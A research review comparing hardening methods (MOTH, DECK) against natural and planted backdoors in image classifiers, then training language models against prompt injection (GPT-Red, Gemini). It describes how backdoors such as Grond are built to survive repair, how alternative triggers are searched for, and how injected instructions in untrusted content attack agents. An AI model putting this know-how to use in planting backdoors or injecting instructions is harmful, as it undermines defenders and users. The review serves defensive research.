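Tao and colleagues hardened the ResNet20 model on CIFAR-10 with different versions of DECK to see what each part contributes. The last column averages the percentage increases over all ordered pairs of classes, as for MOTH.

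| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Average distance | Average increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 91.52 | 22.62 | – |
| Full DECK | 90.31 | 34.60 | 52.66 |
| "Zero" upsampling | 89.83 | 30.92 | 36.30 |
| SWWAE upsampling | 90.97 | 23.75 | 4.63 |
| "Nearest" upsampling | 90.32 | 23.35 | 3.52 |
| Features from a deeper layer | 90.81 | 24.93 | 10.34 |
| No SSIM term | 90.36 | 29.15 | 27.91 |
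| No norm term | 90.27 | 30.10 | 32.38 |
| No content term | 90.13 | 33.42 | 46.48 |
| No smooth term | 90.13 | 33.64 | 47.54 |

The decoder makes the largest difference. With SWWAE or "nearest" upsampling, hardening had almost no effect on the distances. Fixed proportions can't fully explain this, because the "zero" method also has them and still increased the distances by 36.30%. The proportions are also less rigid in a network with many channels than in the small example, because each decoded value combines several channels that can change separately.

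DECK normally takes its features from the encoder's first pooling layer. Taking them from the second reduced the increase to 10.34%. The decoder then has to reverse another pooling step and makes more errors, which limits any benefit of using deeper, more abstract features to express styles.

Among the loss terms, SSIM and norm matter most. Without them, the altered pictures can look very different from the model's normal inputs, and training on such pictures is less useful against weaknesses near those inputs. The content term contributes less, probably because SSIM already has much of the same effect. The differences of five or six points for the content and smooth terms come from a single network, so they may be partly due to chance.

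Longer ordinary training didn't produce a similar gain. When Tao and colleagues trained the same kind of network this way, its average distance was 24.46 after 250 passes through the data and 24.63 after 300.

All the distances in the table come from searches with the full DECK generator. This favours the full version because it trained against the same kind of trigger that the test uses. Tao and colleagues also didn't harden a model with the same kernels everywhere, so it is unclear how much the separate regions, an important part of the design, add to the class distances. The evidence for using separate regions is mainly the Toaster example.

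## Which method hardens most, and how far does the answer depend on the measure?

Among the methods that reduce clean accuracy only slightly, MOTH hardens a model most against patches and DECK hardens it most against changes to the whole image. Neither protects against small changes computed for a single image, so a model still needs standard adversarial training for those.

### The same models, measured twice

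Tao and colleagues hardened the same five models for both MOTH and DECK: three for CIFAR-10 (ResNet20, NiN and VGG19) and two for the house-number photographs of SVHN (NiN and ResNet32). The clean accuracies and training times in the two papers match to the last decimal, so the researchers almost certainly measured the same networks twice. For MOTH they measured the smallest patch that works between two classes, and for DECK the smallest image-wide trigger. Any change in the ranking should therefore come from the measure.

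The table gives averages over the five models. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD with a budget of about 8/255. Patch distance is the size of the patch mask, and feature distance is DECK's measure. A plus sign means the minutes are in addition to the model's original training.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes | Patch distance | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
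| Ordinary | 92.53 | 1.42 | 46.14 | 59.01 | 26.24 |
| Universal adversarial | 91.04 | 1.14 | 188.15 | 69.89 | 26.50 |
| Ordinary, then MOTH | 91.62 | 2.94 | +66.30 | 123.26 | 25.32 |
| Ordinary, then DECK | 91.09 | 1.90 | +21.86 | – | 44.64 |
| Standard adversarial | 81.88 | 47.00 | 498.23 | 153.70 | 38.12 |
| Adversarial, then MOTH | 81.30 | 47.56 | +61.80 | 229.80 | 35.87 |
| Adversarial, then DECK | 81.57 | 46.64 | +19.56 | – | 49.58 |

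The patch distances for DECK are missing because Tao and colleagues measured only one of its models this way.

Averaged over class pairs, universal adversarial training increased the patch distance by 20.80% and MOTH increased it by 112.88%. Their feature distances changed by only 1.62% and −0.27%, while DECK's grew by 63.89%. MOTH therefore looks more than five times as effective as universal adversarial training in tests with patches, but both look ineffective in tests with image-wide triggers.

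The results also vary widely between models. Universal adversarial training increased the patch distance by 20.80% on average, but most of that average comes from ResNet20, where the increase was 81.57%. The average over the other four models is 5.6%. MOTH had both its best and its worst result on the SVHN ResNet32, where the patch distance grew by 190.40% and the feature distance shrank by 23.90%.

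Part of MOTH's lead comes from training on the kind of trigger the test uses. Tao and colleagues also tried a simpler method that trains against one patch per target class, which must work on pictures from all the other classes. This increased the patch distance by 66.20% in about the same time as MOTH. Like universal adversarial training, the simpler method uses one change for many classes, so much of the gap between universal adversarial training's 20.80% and MOTH's 112.88% probably comes from using patches instead of faint patterns.

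The results were similar on four more models, one for CIFAR-10 and three for traffic signs. MOTH increased the patch distance by 128.60% but the feature distance by only 7.34%, whereas DECK increased the feature distance by 57.37%.

### How one distance can grow while the other shrinks

A linear classifier for 100-pixel images shows how hardening against patches could weaken a model against image-wide changes. The classifier computes a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. The attacker has to raise this score by 5 and can change each pixel value by at most 1.

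Suppose ten pixels have a weight of 1 and the other ninety have a weight of 0. A patch then has to cover five of the ten pixels with weight 1. An attacker who shifts the whole image evenly has to raise every pixel value by 0.5.

Suppose hardening spreads the weights out, so that all 100 pixels have a weight of 0.25. A patch then has to cover 20 pixels, four times as many as before. But an even shift of 0.2 is now enough, because every pixel contributes to the score.

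Something similar may have happened in the SVHN ResNet32, although Tao and colleagues did not test this. Their explanation is that the patch search finds triggers with very few pixels on SVHN, so MOTH's training there has little to do with changes to the whole picture. That could explain why the feature distance didn't grow, but not why it fell by almost a quarter.

### Checks with other triggers

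Each method has an advantage when measured with its own trigger generator, so Tao and colleagues remeasured two of the models with a generator for colour filters. They also measured the patch distance of the DECK-hardened ResNet20. The table shows all the results for that network.

| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | Patch distance | Feature distance | Filter distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.49 | 22.62 | 39.04 |
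| Universal adversarial | 96.00 | 23.98 | 41.92 |
| MOTH | 109.70 | 25.92 | 42.78 |
| DECK | 64.29 | 34.60 | 58.14 |
| Standard adversarial | 209.59 | 32.28 | – |

DECK has the largest feature and filter distances but the smallest patch distance of the four hardened models. Its training carries over only slightly to patches, increasing patch distance by about 20%. Tao and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples, where robustness under one limit on the perturbation doesn't guarantee robustness under another.

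The filter results on the SVHN ResNet32 were more extreme. Averaged over class pairs, the filter distance grew by 148.35% with DECK and by 25.79% with universal adversarial training, but shrank by 69.47% with MOTH. These results support DECK's lead on image-wide triggers and make it unlikely that MOTH's poor result on this model was an artefact of DECK's generator. The check is only partly independent because DECK also trains on colour changes.

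DECK's gain on ResNet20 is also less even than it appears in the table. The average filter distance grew by 49%, from 39.04 to 58.14, but the average percentage increase per class pair was only 20.42%, so pairs that started far apart must have gained more than close pairs.

For patches, Tao and colleagues repeated the measurement on one CIFAR-10 network with the ABS scanner's trigger search. MOTH's increase was 289.68% with ABS and 107.60% with the usual search. The size of the gain depends heavily on the search, but MOTH clearly outperformed the two backdoor-removal methods in the comparison with both searches.

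MOTH did better against image-wide triggers on ten clean traffic-sign models from the TrojAI programme, which had already received adversarial training. Tao and colleagues report that the feature distance grew by 34.42% with MOTH and by 88.81% with DECK. But in four of the ten models, MOTH's average distance fell even though the reported average percentage change was positive. In one, the distance fell from 4.69 to 4.61 while the average percentage change was +27.76%. Close pairs had moved apart and distant pairs had moved closer together, which is probably a good trade-off for the defender.

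DECK also lost its speed advantage on these larger models, taking about 112 minutes per model compared with about 100 for MOTH. On the five smaller models, it had taken only a third of MOTH's time.

### More accuracy or more kinds of protection

DECK seems to offer a better trade-off than adversarial training. The ordinary models hardened with DECK have 91.09% clean accuracy and an average feature distance of 44.64, while the adversarially trained models have 81.88% and 38.12. Training an ordinary model and then hardening it with DECK takes 68 minutes on average, about a seventh of the time adversarial training takes.

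DECK's advantage in average feature distance depends on a single model, the SVHN ResNet32, where the distance was 87.20 with DECK and 47.54 with adversarial training. Without this model, the averages are 34.0 for DECK and 35.8 for adversarial training. Including the four additional models, DECK has the larger distance on four of nine and adversarial training on five. But DECK has the higher clean accuracy on all nine.

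Whether MOTH or adversarial training produces the larger average patch distance depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the average was about 108 with MOTH and 200 with adversarial training, but adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by nearly 16 points. On SVHN, the average was 146 with MOTH and 84 with adversarial training.

DECK's other disadvantage is its low robust accuracy of 1.90%. The ordinary models had only 1.42% to begin with, so DECK could cause "no robustness loss", as Tao and colleagues put it, and still leave the models vulnerable. An attacker who computes a separate perturbation for each picture fools them about 98% of the time, with or without DECK.

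The claim means more for models that had some robustness to lose. When Tao and colleagues applied DECK to the adversarially trained models, average robust accuracy fell only from 47.00% to 46.64%, and clean accuracy fell by about 0.3 points. The average feature distance grew from 38.12 to 49.58, the largest in the comparison. Each model's robust accuracy is a whole tenth of a per cent, which suggests that the researchers attacked 1,000 pictures per model. The drop of 0.36 points would then be about four pictures per model on average.

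Further training doesn't always preserve robustness this well. Neural Cleanse, which retrains on a recovered patch, lowered the average robust accuracy of the same models to 42.70% and their feature distance to 32.42. MOTH preserved robust accuracy and greatly increased the patch distance, but its effect on the feature distance again varied by dataset, with increases on all three CIFAR-10 models and decreases on both SVHN models.

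A defender who can accept about 82% clean accuracy can therefore also protect an adversarially trained model against either patches or image-wide triggers. Tao and colleagues call MOTH and DECK complementary but report no results for a model hardened with both.

### How fair were the comparisons?

Universal adversarial training was at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10 because Tao and colleagues gave it a budget of 4/255, half of what Shafahi and colleagues had used. They chose the smaller budget to limit the loss of clean accuracy. The resulting models were also less robust to attacks on single pictures. Their accuracy under PGD was below 1%, compared with 17.21% for the wide network that Shafahi and colleagues trained with the larger budget.

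A small budget can't be the whole explanation. The SVHN models had a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), larger than the one for standard adversarial training on the same data, yet the patch distance changed by only +6.99% and −8.86%. Tao and colleagues point out that a universal perturbation may push pictures of dogs into several wrong classes, while class distance measures how hard it is to push them all into one. Training against universal perturbations therefore may not increase class distance much.

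MOTH and DECK change a finished model, so comparing the model before and after isolates their effect, but universal adversarial training starts from scratch, so chance differences between two training runs can affect the result. For example, it gave ResNet20 a feature distance of 23.98, slightly above the ordinary model's 22.62, but an ordinary model trained for longer reached 24.46.

Universal adversarial training starts from scratch, which also distorts the comparison of training times. Its 188.15 minutes include learning the task, while the times for MOTH and DECK don't. Adding the ordinary training gives about 112 minutes for MOTH and 68 for DECK. The universal method is still the slowest of the three. It took four times as long as ordinary training in the experiments of Tao and colleagues, but only about twice as long in those of Shafahi and colleagues. Tao and colleagues don't explain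 the difference, but their version may have been less efficient.

On ResNet20, DECK increased the feature distance by 52.66% and MOTH by 14.04%, though they lost almost the same clean accuracy (1.21 and 1.18 points). A method that loses more accuracy can usually harden more, and DECK lost slightly more than MOTH on average (1.44 points against 0.91), but the ResNet20 results show that this difference doesn't explain DECK's lead in feature distance.

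The adversarially trained models are weak by today's standards. On CIFAR-10 they average about 75% clean and 42% robust accuracy, partly because the networks are small. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had higher clean and robust accuracy, and the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard labels clean pictures more accurately than any of the three DECK-hardened CIFAR-10 models. The nine-point accuracy gap is therefore little help to a defender choosing a method for a large network today, and the 2022 experiments can't show how far apart the classes are in such a network.

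### False alarms from a backdoor scanner

A backdoor scanner's false alarms can be used to check hardening without measuring class distance directly. Hardening the wrongly flagged clean models with MOTH had cut the false alarms of the best scanner in the fourth TrojAI round from 32 to 6. When Tao and colleagues ran the same kind of test with DECK, false alarms fell from 14 to 0, and the scanner again caught all the poisoned models it had caught before. The hardened models lost about 0.1 points of clean accuracy both times.

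These results don't show that DECK is better than MOTH at preventing false alarms, because the two experiments started with different numbers of flagged models. The papers don't explain the difference. The scanner may have been looking for patches in one experiment and colour filters in the other, since the round included both kinds of trigger.

The false alarm rate is also unclear, because neither paper states whether the 32 false alarms came from the training set or the test set. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes a training set of 1,008 models for this round, half of them poisoned, so 32 false alarms would mean the scanner wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge Round 4 Test Dataset* contains 288 models, also half poisoned, which would put the rate at about 22%.

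The check was also not fully independent. The scanner was a version of ABS, which several of the same researchers had developed, and Reese and colleagues list members of those researchers' Purdue University group among the programme's competing teams. The scanner's search for small triggers also resembles the one MOTH trains against. The check shows that hardening removes the weaknesses this scanner looks for, but a scanner that works differently might still raise alarms.

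Reese and colleagues describe another way to reduce false alarms, Ex-Ray, which examines a suspicious trigger instead of hardening the model. It looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between pictures of two classes also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons through which the trigger works. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger exploits an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Because it doesn't change the model, a buyer can also use it on a model of unknown origin.

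## Do hardened models withstand backdoors that the training did not generate?

Hardened models often withstand these backdoors if the attacker's trigger resembles the ones the defender generated. MOTH and DECK removed nearly all the injected backdoors of the kinds they target and weakened several other kinds. Much less evidence exists about backdoors designed to survive hardening. Some newer backdoors have survived related defences, but those experiments did not include MOTH or DECK.

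### MOTH against patches and other triggers

Tao and colleagues used MOTH to repair 59 poisoned traffic-sign models. This was a favourable test, because the triggers were polygons on the signs and MOTH generates patches. MOTH reduced the average attack success rate to about 1%, while the best of three alternatives left it at 26.75%. Neural Cleanse removed only 7 of the 59 backdoors and brought the attack success rate of another 4 below 25%. None of the methods reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points on average.

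Tao and colleagues explain that each planted trigger worked on only one class of sign. Neural Cleanse searches once and trains on the smallest patch it finds, which may be a natural backdoor instead of the planted one. MOTH works through many pairs of classes and searches again as the model changes, so it has more chances to find a trigger close to the polygon.

They also tried MOTH on three kinds of trigger that it does not generate. Reflection backdoors make a picture look as if another scene were reflected in it. On four models with these backdoors, MOTH lowered the attack's average success rate from about 94% to 8.98%. Composite backdoors use a mixture of ordinary features as the trigger, and MOTH did worst on these. On four models, it lowered the success rates from between 87.60% and 99.51% to between 17.60% and 44.50%. These features are probably hard to unlearn because the model also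 needs them for ordinary pictures.

Against the third kind, the colour filter, MOTH brought the success rate below 3.1% on 23 of 28 models, but on the other five the rate fell by only 48 to 80 points. Tao and colleagues then replaced the patch search with a search for a new mean and standard deviation of the pixel values, which acts as a simple colour filter. This version reduced the success rate to nearly zero on 27 models and to about 10% on the last. The rest of the method stayed the same, so the improvement came from generating the right kind of trigger.

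### The models behind DECK's average

Tao and colleagues used DECK on 50 poisoned models, and the average attack success rate fell from 99.06% to 1.94%.

In 34 of these 50 models, all from the TrojAI programme, the trigger was an Instagram-style colour filter, and DECK reduced the backdoor's average success rate to 0.55%. On the other 16, it reduced the average from 97.16% to 4.90%. The average over all 50 is (34 × 0.55 + 16 × 4.90) / 50 = 1.94%. This figure depends mainly on colour filters, and DECK's generator has a layer that is itself a simple colour filter. Giving each of the six kinds of attack equal weight would raise the average to about 3.0%.

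The table shows average success rates in per cent for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Models | Before repair | After MOTH | After DECK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour filter | 34 | 100 | – | 0.6 |
| Blended random pattern | 2 | 96.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Stripes | 2 | 92.9 | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 3 | 99.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Clean-label grid | 1 | 98.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Sunrise style (DFST) | 8 | 97.6 | 57.3 | 7.5 |

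The clean-label trigger is a patch, a 2 × 2 grid in the corner of the picture, but Tao and colleagues count the attack as pervasive, presumably because the attacker also adds faint perturbations to the poisoned training pictures.

DECK did worst against DFST, the attack that uses a generative network. After DECK, DFST still worked on 14.22% of pictures for one CIFAR-10 network and on 12.33% for a network trained on STL-10, a ten-class photo collection. DFST also accounts for most of DECK's lead over MOTH. For the eight models with other attacks in the lower five rows, the attacks still worked on an average of 2.3% of pictures after DECK and 6.1% after MOTH.

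Some of the remaining attack successes may be ordinary mistakes. The repaired STL-10 networks mislabel about 30% of clean pictures, so each wrong class would receive about 3% of them even without a trigger. Two of the four STL-10 results, 2.67% and 4.78%, are close to that. Ordinary mistakes would not explain the 14.22% result, because that CIFAR-10 network mislabels only about 12% of clean pictures, or about 1% per wrong class.

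### Other ways to repair the same models

Tao and colleagues compared DECK with several other repair methods. Standard fine-tuning trains the poisoned model further on clean pictures. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses the fine-tuned model as a teacher and trains the poisoned model to match the teacher's internal features. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) disturbs the neurons' weights to find the most sensitive ones, then switches them off. The ABS scanner can also repair a model by searching for a filter-like trigger and retraining the model on it.

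The table gives the average attack success rate and loss of clean accuracy for the 16 models without colour filters, and the number of filter backdoors each method removed.

| Method | Success rate after repair (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Filter backdoors removed, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 67.13 | 1.65 | 17 |
| ANP | 45.96 | 4.28 | 15 |
| ABS | 41.38 | 2.32 | 15 |
| MOTH | 31.68 | 2.42 | 28 |
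| NAD | 31.03 | 2.82 | 21 |
| DECK | 4.90 | 1.83 | 34 |

Standard fine-tuning was the only method that lost less accuracy than DECK, but it left most of the backdoors working. Two other methods, one based on pruning and one on combining two sets of weights, left backdoor success rates of around 50% and lost about 4 points of accuracy. On the filter models, every method in the table lost less than 0.3 points except ANP, which lost 1.16.

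DFST also explains much of the gap here. NAD left an average success rate of about 57% on the DFST models but 4.8% on the other eight, not much worse than DECK's. DFST is designed to avoid concentrating the backdoor in a few neurons, so a method like ANP has little to switch off. On one CIFAR-10 network, ANP did lower DFST's success rate to 20.67%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.95% to 83.34%.

All six attacks existed before DECK. Tao and colleagues had compared DECK's decoders on a network poisoned with DFST, so they knew what the generator had to imitate. These results show that one generator can cover several known attacks, but an attack designed to defeat it is a harder test.

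### An attacker who knows about DECK

Tao and colleagues simulated such an attacker on ResNet20, a small network, using CIFAR-10. They applied DECK during the poisoning and optimised the trigger at the same time. One term in the loss rewarded predictions of the target label, and another kept the trigger faint. They then repaired the poisoned network with DECK.

| Before → after repair (%) | Poisoning rate 20% | Poisoning rate 50% |
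|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.64 → 83.94 | 67.86 → 75.71 |
| Attack success rate | 60.43 → 9.94 | 74.94 → 4.42 |

A clean network of this type is 91.52% accurate. The attacker's model was therefore about 8 points less accurate in the first case and 24 points less accurate in the second, and the trigger still failed on at least a quarter of pictures. Many customers would reject the second model after a quick test on ordinary pictures.

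Tao and colleagues attribute the attack's poor results to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. The backdoor needs a short path to the target class, but hardening the model during poisoning lengthens that path. This explanation is plausible for this attack, but other attackers wouldn't have to harden the model while poisoning it. They could look for a trigger that DECK's generator imitates badly, or change the weights so that the search is less likely to find the trigger. DECK's tests also left out composite backdoors, which were the hardest for MOTH.

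The experiment used one small network and a backdoor that was weak before the repair, so it gives little evidence about a competent attacker. A more convincing test would start with a poisoned model that has about 91% clean accuracy and a backdoor success rate near 100%. Even the weak backdoor may not have been fully removed. At the 20% poisoning rate, the repaired network mislabels about 16% of clean pictures, an average of just under 2% per wrong class, while the trigger still works on 9.94%.

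### Grond: a backdoor spread over many neurons

Grond is the backdoor whose success rate did not fall when its creators trained three CIFAR-10 networks adversarially. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) assumes an attacker who trains the model and then supplies it to users. The attack has three steps:

1. Train a clean model and compute one perturbation, within a budget of 8/255, that moves most pictures towards the target class.
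2. Add this perturbation to some of the target class's training pictures, keep their correct labels, and train a new model on the data.
3. After each pass through the data, find the neurons that could amplify a change in the input much more than others in the same layer. Replace their weights with the layer's average.

The third step counters repair methods that look for a few neurons responding strongly to the trigger. The attacker keeps weakening these neurons during training, so the network has to spread the backdoor over many others.

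On one CIFAR-10 network, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM, which reduces unusually large weights, lowered the attack's success rate from 96.81% to 2.37% when the attacker skipped the third step. When the attacker included that step, the success rate was still 92.02% after the repair. On another network, with 5% of the training set poisoned, Grond's success rate started at 98.04%, and none of the nine repair methods brought it below 80%.

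One of the nine, I-BAU, searches for a universal perturbation and trains the network against it. Grond's trigger is a universal perturbation, yet it still worked on 93.92% of pictures after I-BAU. The search may have found other perturbations that also fooled the network, so that training against them didn't disable the planted one.

I-BAU also performed badly against simpler attacks in this study. A BadNets patch still worked on 76.02% of pictures, far more than in the earlier tests by Wei and colleagues and by Chai and Chen. The defender had only about 500 pictures, at most a fifth as many as in those tests. The FT-SAM results are better evidence of Grond's strength, because FT-SAM reduced the BadNets patch's success rate to 2.84% but left Grond's at 80.07%.

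The study tested 17 defences, but neither MOTH nor DECK was among them. MOTH generates compact patches and DECK penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, whereas Grond's trigger looks like faint noise, so neither method would be likely to generate a close copy of Grond's trigger. Training against different triggers might still weaken the backdoor.

### Searching for another trigger after the repair

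A repair might disable the planted trigger but leave other ways to activate the same backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, call these alternative triggers. They argue that a network reduces a picture to far fewer numbers than the picture has pixels, so many changes to the picture could have the same effect inside the network.

They look at the 512 features that the network computes just before its final layer. Let μ_clean be the average features of correctly labelled clean pictures, and let μ_trig be the average for the same pictures with the planted trigger. The backdoor direction is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

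$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|}.$$

With only two features, the clean average might be (1, 2) and the triggered average (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying a picture's features by these two numbers and adding the results measures how far the picture lies along the backdoor direction. The clean average gives 2.2, the triggered average gives 7.2, and a picture with features (2.5, 4) gives 4.7, halfway between them.

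To check the direction d, Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean pictures along it without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

Their search for alternative triggers then changes the pixels to maximise

$$J(x)=-L\big(f_\theta(x),\,t\big)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),\,d\rangle .$$

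Here t is the backdoor's target class, φ(x) is the picture's features, and the angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add measurement in the example. The first term rewards the target label. The second rewards movement along the backdoor direction, and β sets its weight. The search takes up to 200 PGD steps and produces a separate perturbation for each picture. The tester also needs the planted trigger to compute d.

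With a budget of 32/255, the search made unrepaired CIFAR-10 models assign 92% to 100% of pictures to the target class. Abad and colleagues then tried it on models repaired with either NAD or BAN, which fine-tunes a model while adding harmful noise to its neurons. They gave NAD a teacher trained on clean data, which should be more reliable than the teacher in the DECK experiments, a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned model. The table gives success rates in per cent for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. In the Input-Aware attack, a network generates a different trigger for each picture.

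| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blended picture | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

According to the paper's introduction, alternative triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time after the planted trigger's success rate had dropped to the level of random guessing. The rates for BAN and NAD are lower, between 63% and 87%. In a third repair, the defender knows the planted trigger and fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled pictures that carry it. This suppressed the planted trigger in most cases, though not for Input-Aware, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. The paper shows the results of this third repair only in charts,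 which may be the source of the 90% figure.

### Alternative triggers or ordinary adversarial examples?

Normal networks also have targeted adversarial examples, so an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for every picture doesn't need a backdoor. The perturbation budget matters here because the main text uses 32/255 for the unrepaired models, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The appendix gives 8/255 as the default, and the tables for BAN and NAD don't state a budget.

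Abad and colleagues recognise this problem and point out that an attack could make the model classify a cat as a dog through the backdoor or through ordinary dog features. Targeted PGD, which uses only the first term of J, reached the target class for 98.18% of pictures on the CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets patch, at a budget of 8/255. They added the second term to make the search use the backdoor. In their measurements, the resulting perturbations moved the features further along d than those from targeted PGD, and the difference grew with β.

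This doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The search is designed to maximise movement along d, so it would produce a lot of it even if the repair had removed the backdoor. The features also come from just before the final layer, where moving along d mainly raises the target class's score. Any targeted attack has to raise that score relative to the others, so an ordinary adversarial example could easily move in a similar direction.

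We can't tell how much of the 63–87% comes from the backdoor, because Abad and colleagues don't report two comparisons. The first is how often a targeted attack with the same budget reaches the same class on a clean model. They did train clean models, but they report only that the planted trigger had no effect on them beyond chance. The second is how often attacks on the poisoned models reach other classes, which would show whether the backdoor's target was unusually easy to reach.

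Abad and colleagues also tried to repair poisoned models by fine-tuning them on pictures with alternative triggers and correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the original triggers still worked more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors. The researchers take this as evidence that the backdoor offers many routes to the target class, but fine-tuning on ordinary adversarial examples could give a similar result, since five passes with only a tenth of the pictures altered is a weak form of adversarial training.

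Earlier work by Niu and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on poisoned models led to the backdoor's target class more than 40% of the time, but Abad and colleagues found that the target was one of the least common outcomes. For WaNet, it came up only 1.03% of the time. They suggest that untargeted attacks cross the nearest decision boundary, which usually isn't the backdoor's. Their networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may also have affected the result. Repair methods that rely on untargeted attacks to expose the backdoor would work poorly on models like these.

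Abad and colleagues did not test MOTH or DECK. Perturbations computed separately for each picture would probably fool models hardened with either method, because neither protects an ordinary model against adversarial examples. Their success would be weak evidence that the backdoor had survived. A single alternative trigger that worked on most pictures would be much stronger evidence, and more useful to an attacker, who could reuse it without further computation. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such a trigger to future work.

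### How narrow the usual tests are

Backdoor defences in general have had limited testing. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on such defences from 2018 to 2025. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Most tests used simple, visible patches. Few used attacks that keep the correct labels, and almost none included an attacker who knew about the defence.

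The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and four network designs. The defences' results varied substantially with the setup. The defences they retested on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks did much worse than the original papers had reported.

DFST accounts for most of DECK's advantage, but how well it survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the setup. In the DECK experiments, it still worked on more than 60% of pictures after standard fine-tuning of one CIFAR-10 network. In the Grond study, from another laboratory, ordinary fine-tuning of a different CIFAR-10 network reduced its success rate to 2.07%.

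The review's percentages evidently leave MOTH out, because the review counts no papers from the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where MOTH appeared. MOTH's and DECK's tests were broader than most in some respects. The TrojAI models came from NIST, not from the defenders, and they used 16 network designs and had up to 45 classes. Both papers report computing times, and DECK's tests included two attacks that keep the correct labels.

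The tests also covered a limited range of models and attackers. Half of the 16 DECK models without filter backdoors were CIFAR-10 networks, and neither paper reports removing a planted backdoor from an ImageNet model. The only test against an attacker who knew the defence was DECK's experiment with ResNet20.

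## Does hardening with generated attacks work on language models?

Hardening works on language models when later attacks resemble the generated ones. In the newest large test, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the output of an automated attacker, whose success rate against the finished model was below 4%. Planted backdoors are harder to remove. In an Anthropic experiment, a backdoor still worked every time after training on generated prompts. Methods that alter a model's internal numbers instead of its input text have done better, but only on small models.

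### From pixels to words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can raise a pixel value from 100 to 101, but can't change a token such as "cat" by a similarly small amount. The gradient can suggest which tokens to try, but a step along it rarely ends at a real token, so the search needs many more trials than it does for images.

A language model's output is also open-ended, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. The defender therefore has to define a bad answer, and often uses another model as the judge. A backdoor's trigger may be a phrase anywhere in the prompt or a situation, such as the prompt giving the year as 2024.

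Some methods generate attacks as text, and others change the numbers inside the model. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and every layer then computes new lists, called activations. These numbers vary continuously, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. If "cat" had the embedding (0.2, 0.7), adding (0.1, −0.1) would give (0.3, 0.6), which may not belong to any token, in which case nobody could type the attack. Training against such changes only helps if real attacks push the model's internal numbers in similar directions.

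### Training against another model's attacks

Developers commonly train language models against attacks written as text. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes combining automated attack generation with adversarial training as common practice in both industry and research. Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or other content that the model reads during a task.

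OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, is itself a language model. In each round of its training, a defender model works on a task, and the attacker can insert an instruction into one piece of untrusted content, such as a search result. It can test several versions on the defender before submitting one. The attacker receives a reward if the injected instruction succeeds, and the defender receives one for resisting it and completing the original task. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, then updates both models. Attack and defence alternate as they do in adversarial training of image models, but here a language model searches for the attacks.

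In smaller experiments, attackers that kept learning produced more robust defenders than attackers with fixed weights. Precomputed attacks had also worked badly in early attempts to train image models against universal perturbations. With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders.

GPT-5.6 was trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. One dataset from each type of task and all the agentic coding tasks were also kept out of training and used for testing. GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. The figure of less than 4% comes from another exercise, based on a public competition, in which GPT-Red could develop new attacks against each model. Attacks that people had written for the competition all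 failed.

The test that produced the 4% figure favours GPT-5.6, because the model had trained on attacks from the same attacker. A test with patches favours MOTH in the same way. The human attacks are more independent, but they were a fixed set that nobody had adapted to GPT-5.6.

An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind shows that testing on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on thousands of generated attacks paired with safe responses, and also used reinforcement learning. They first tested it on 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then generated new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for attempts to extract a passport number.

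| Tool under attack | Attack program | Form of the attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, included in training | TAP | ordinary language | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, included in training | Actor Critic | ordinary language | 66.2 | 40.8 |
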